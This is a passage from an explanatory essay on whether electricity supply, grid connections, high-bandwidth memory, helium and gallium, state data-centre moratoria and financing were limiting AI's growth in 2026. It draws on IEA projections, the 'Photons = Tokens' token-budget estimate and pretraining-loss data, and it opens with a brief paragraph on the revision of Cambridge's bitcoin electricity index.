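Whether the impact was small depended on estimates that later changed. The University of Cambridge launched a widely used index of bitcoin's electricity consumption in 2019. Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, announced its first major revision, after evidence that the index had periodically overestimated miners' electricity use. Some figures that bitcoin's critics took from it before the revision were therefore probably too high.

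## Whether electricity, chips and materials are limiting AI in 2026

Someone who says physical limits are holding AI back could mean that the world cannot supply more electricity, chips or materials at any price. They could also mean that shortages only delay AI's growth, because power lines and factories take longer to build than data centres, or that growth is still possible but has become too expensive to be profitable.

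If AI had hit a ceiling, its use of electricity and chips would stop growing for years, however much buyers offered. If the problem were delay, buyers would face long waits and high prices for a few items, and both would ease as new power lines and factories opened. If cost were the limit, companies would abandon projects for which they already had power and chips, and lenders would demand higher returns before funding new ones. Delay can also add to a project's cost, since its owner pays interest while waiting.

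### Electricity use and national supply

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, around 3% of world demand. Those totals equal average loads of about 55 GW and 108 GW.

The IEA's full report, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), gives separate figures for AI-focused data centres, which hold large numbers of specialised AI chips. Their electricity consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple, to about 465 TWh, by 2030. On those figures, they used a little under a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 and would use almost half in 2030. Growth of 50% in a year makes it unlikely that they had already reached a limit.

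Data centres in the United States used 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025, or 4.8% of national demand, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a study of how to power them. Using 200 TWh in a year means drawing about 23 GW on average. An often quoted figure for 2024, 183 TWh, works out to about 21 GW. American power stations can produce around 1,250 GW and averaged about 477 GW in 2023, so data centres use roughly a twentieth of what the country generates.

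Computing can also grow much faster than electricity use. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by 30 to 40% a year. At 35% a year, chips would do about 4.5 times as much computing per watt after five years, so three times the electricity would support more than 13 times the computing. This estimate is probably too high, because older chips stay in service and the IEA says hardware gains are slowing. But it leaves out better software, which has produced some of the largest savings so far.

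AI might affect energy demand more through the wider economy than through data centres. Data centres' projected use of 950 TWh in 2030 is less than 1% of final energy. The IEA estimates that faster growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, while known uses of AI could save about 3% of final energy if companies adopted them widely. These estimates assume a far smaller boost to growth than the 10 to 20% a year that worried Hagens.

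### The token budget

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, tried to test directly whether electricity or hardware was holding AI back. They count AI's output in tokens, the chunks of three or four characters in which language models read and write text. They estimate that AI in the United States used 65 TWh in 2024 and that a token takes 0.0005 watt-hours (Wh), which gives

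65 TWh ÷ 0.0005 Wh per token = 1.3 × 10^17 tokens a year

Shared among 8 billion people, that is about 44,500 tokens each per day. They estimate actual use in mid-2024 at around 125 tokens per person per day. Because the electricity could have supported far more output, they infer that hardware deployment was the binding constraint. For 2028 they use the top of a projected range, 326 TWh, or 7.2% of American generation. With no improvement in efficiency, this would support 225,000 tokens per person per day, roughly the length of a novel.

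The inference about 2024 doesn't follow. The 65 TWh is an estimate of the electricity AI consumed, which required chips that were already installed and running. If that electricity produced only 125 tokens per person per day, each token took about 0.18 Wh, roughly 350 times the model's figure. Either the model's energy per token is too low, its token count is too low, or most of the electricity was used for something else. Litowitz and colleagues allow 30 to 40% for training, which explains little of the difference. They also acknowledge that they compare world demand with American electricity, and including other countries' data centres would make the difference larger.

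Their conclusion may still be right for the simpler reason that AI used only about 1.6% of the electricity generated in the United States in 2024. They also calculate the minimum energy a token could use, based on the minimum needed to erase a bit of information. A token today uses about 5 × 10^19 times that much, so physics allows enormous improvement, although engineers may never be able to achieve most of it.

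### Faster progress in 2026

AI models have recently been improving faster, at least by one measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published data on the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

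The fall in loss is evidence that limits on electricity, chips and materials have not stopped progress, because loss would have levelled off if they had. They may still have slowed it, since loss might have fallen even faster with more chips. The fall also doesn't show what the improvement cost or whether a limit will hold back progress in 2028. It is only indirect evidence about energy, because better methods can lower loss without any extra electricity.

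The acceleration may be partly a one-off. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, using computing capacity it already had. The data fit that explanation fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, even though later stages of training made the newer model much more capable. Mowshowitz also noted that the test set was small and that another commentator suspected a measurement artefact.

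*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Even if gw is right and OpenAI's recent pace doesn't last, OpenAI evidently had enough chips and power in 2026 to make large gains.

### Grid connections

The case that these constraints are delaying AI is much stronger, starting with the grid. A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver enough of it to a particular site. Suppose a substation can carry 500 megawatts (MW, or thousandths of a GW) and the towns it serves draw 400 MW on the coldest evenings. That leaves 100 MW, so a 300 MW data centre would be 200 MW short on those evenings, even if power stations elsewhere had capacity to spare.

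The IEA reports that a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places, while a large technology company can build a data centre in two years or less. A company can sometimes avoid the wait by agreeing to cut its electricity use when the grid is full. If those cold evenings add up to 100 hours a year, the data centre in the example would give up less than 1% of its annual electricity. The IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections to companies that agree to such cuts.

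Developers in the United States are also planning their own gas-fired power stations. Satellite images indicate that about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW data centre relying on its own gas plant would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity, because it needs spare generators and has to cope with rapid swings in demand. Gas turbines are also in short supply. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

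### Turbines, memory and materials

The IEA's figures from early 2026 give a sense of how long the main items take:

| Item | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| New chip factory | About 2 years to bring into operation |

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The computing equipment in shortest supply was high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. A leading system had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Producing it takes three times as much silicon wafer as producing the same amount of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' stocks fell from almost four months of supply to about three weeks.

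The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, analysts think memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year, broadly the rate in the agency's central projection. Memory is thus a bottleneck like the refineries in Kaminska's account of motor fuel, and faster grid connections alone would not raise output much. But the bottleneck has already moved once. Packaging, the last stage of chip production, was one of the main constraints in 2025, and manufacturers are now building memory factories. This pattern fits a delay in AI's growth better than a fixed limit on it.

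Supplies of materials can be interrupted more suddenly. Chip factories use helium for cooling and cleaning, and the most advanced factories have no substitute for it. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war in the Middle East damaged its plants in 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had bought more than half their helium from the Gulf. They kept production going by using stocks and buying from other suppliers.

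Some of the electrical equipment in data centres depends on minerals from a few producers, notably China, and governments have restricted trade in several of these minerals. Gallium, used in some efficient power chips, comes almost entirely from China. An export ban could stop production within months, even if the ore remained plentiful. These risks are serious, but they differ from the gradual depletion that concerns Hagens.

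Prices are not conclusive evidence about depletion either. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation, and won on all five. Litowitz and colleagues point out that, according to the investor Jeremy Grantham, Simon would have lost on four of the five if the bet had run to 2011. The jump in memory prices covers little more than a year, so it is poor evidence of what chips will cost in the 2030s.

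### State limits on data centres

Some of the delay is political. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres in New York for up to one year, according to her press release on WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. During the pause, officials will study the centres' effects on energy, water and air quality. Projects can continue if the state had already accepted their permit applications as complete. Hochul also wants data centres to either pay more for their electricity or supply their own.

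According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), the pause covers projects that need more than 50 MW. More than 12 GW of large projects, including data centres, were waiting for grid connections in the state. New York was the first state to impose such a moratorium, but legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, and Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium that its governor vetoed. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul's desk in December.

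A company that is refused a permit in New York can still build in another state, and at least 37 states had tax incentives for data centres in late 2025. One state's pause therefore does little to slow national growth, though a dozen such laws might slow it considerably, especially in places that already have strong grids. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025.

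### Disputed forecasts

The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI Is Power-Hungry* that a lack of generating capacity may severely limit AI's growth. He cites a US Department of Energy estimate that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12% by 2028. Solar and wind made up almost 90% of the capacity added in the first eight months of 2024, but the Trump administration has cut subsidies for renewables and tried to block projects. Krugman adds that the United States could expand faster if it chose to, so he attributes the delay to policy.

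He also objects that ordinary customers pay for the new capacity and points to retail electricity prices, which had risen at an annual rate of 9% over six months. Data centres probably caused only part of that rise. An analysis cited in *From Grid to Chip* (2026) found that they raised American wholesale prices by 2 to 6% on average over the whole period from 2021 to 2025, and by more near large clusters.

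Amory Lovins, a physicist and longtime advocate of energy efficiency, takes nearly the opposite view from Krugman. He argues that forecasts of AI's electricity demand are speculative and that utilities risk building too much. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet have criticised many estimates of computing's energy use for lacking rigour.

In Texas, large users, mostly data centres, had asked to connect about 63 GW by December 2024 and more than 230 GW by January 2026, although the state's record demand is 85 GW. *AI for AI* puts planned data-centre capacity in Texas at roughly 100 GW and says the grid operator forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI data centres in 2025. A utility that built for the largest of these figures could leave its other customers paying for unused capacity for decades.

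The national figures are harder to interpret. Data centres used 4.8% of American electricity in 2025, and their share would have to rise to two and a half times that level to reach 12% by 2028. Lovins could take the slow start as a sign that the forecast was inflated, and Krugman as a sign that shortages were already holding AI back. The IEA has left its central projection almost unchanged because it expects booming investment and worsening bottlenecks to roughly offset each other until 2030. It sees a wider range of outcomes after that.

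### Cost and financing

Expensive electricity is unlikely to make AI unprofitable by itself. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, according to the IEA. Spread over five years, $45,000 is $9,000 a year. Running one kilowatt continuously for a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $613, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the data centre and its power by about 6%.

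Waiting for power is much more expensive. If finished equipment sat idle for a year, the owner would lose $9,000 of its useful life, nearly the cost of 15 years of electricity. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), an analysis of American sites, reaches the same conclusion. The cost of waiting helps explain why developers will pay for inefficient gas plants on site.

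The larger financial risk is the cost of the data centres. The IEA expects them to require $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. Recovering that over five years would take $780 billion a year, before interest, staff and electricity. The largest technology companies' planned spending for 2026 will use almost all the cash they generate, so they are borrowing more. Major AI model providers reported a fivefold rise in revenue over the past year, but investors had become more cautious by February 2026. By then, most companies in the AI supply chain had stopped growing in value, except for chip manufacturers, which benefited from the memory shortage.

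AI shares fell sharply that autumn. Earlier in the year, the IEA had reported growing concern in the stock and debt markets that spending on data centres was outpacing revenue from AI. The drop in share prices suggests that this concern persisted, but it does not show that existing data centres lose money or that AI has run out of power. Shorter waits for turbines and memory in 2027 would not prove that suppliers had caught up, because waits will also shorten if lenders cut back and companies order less.
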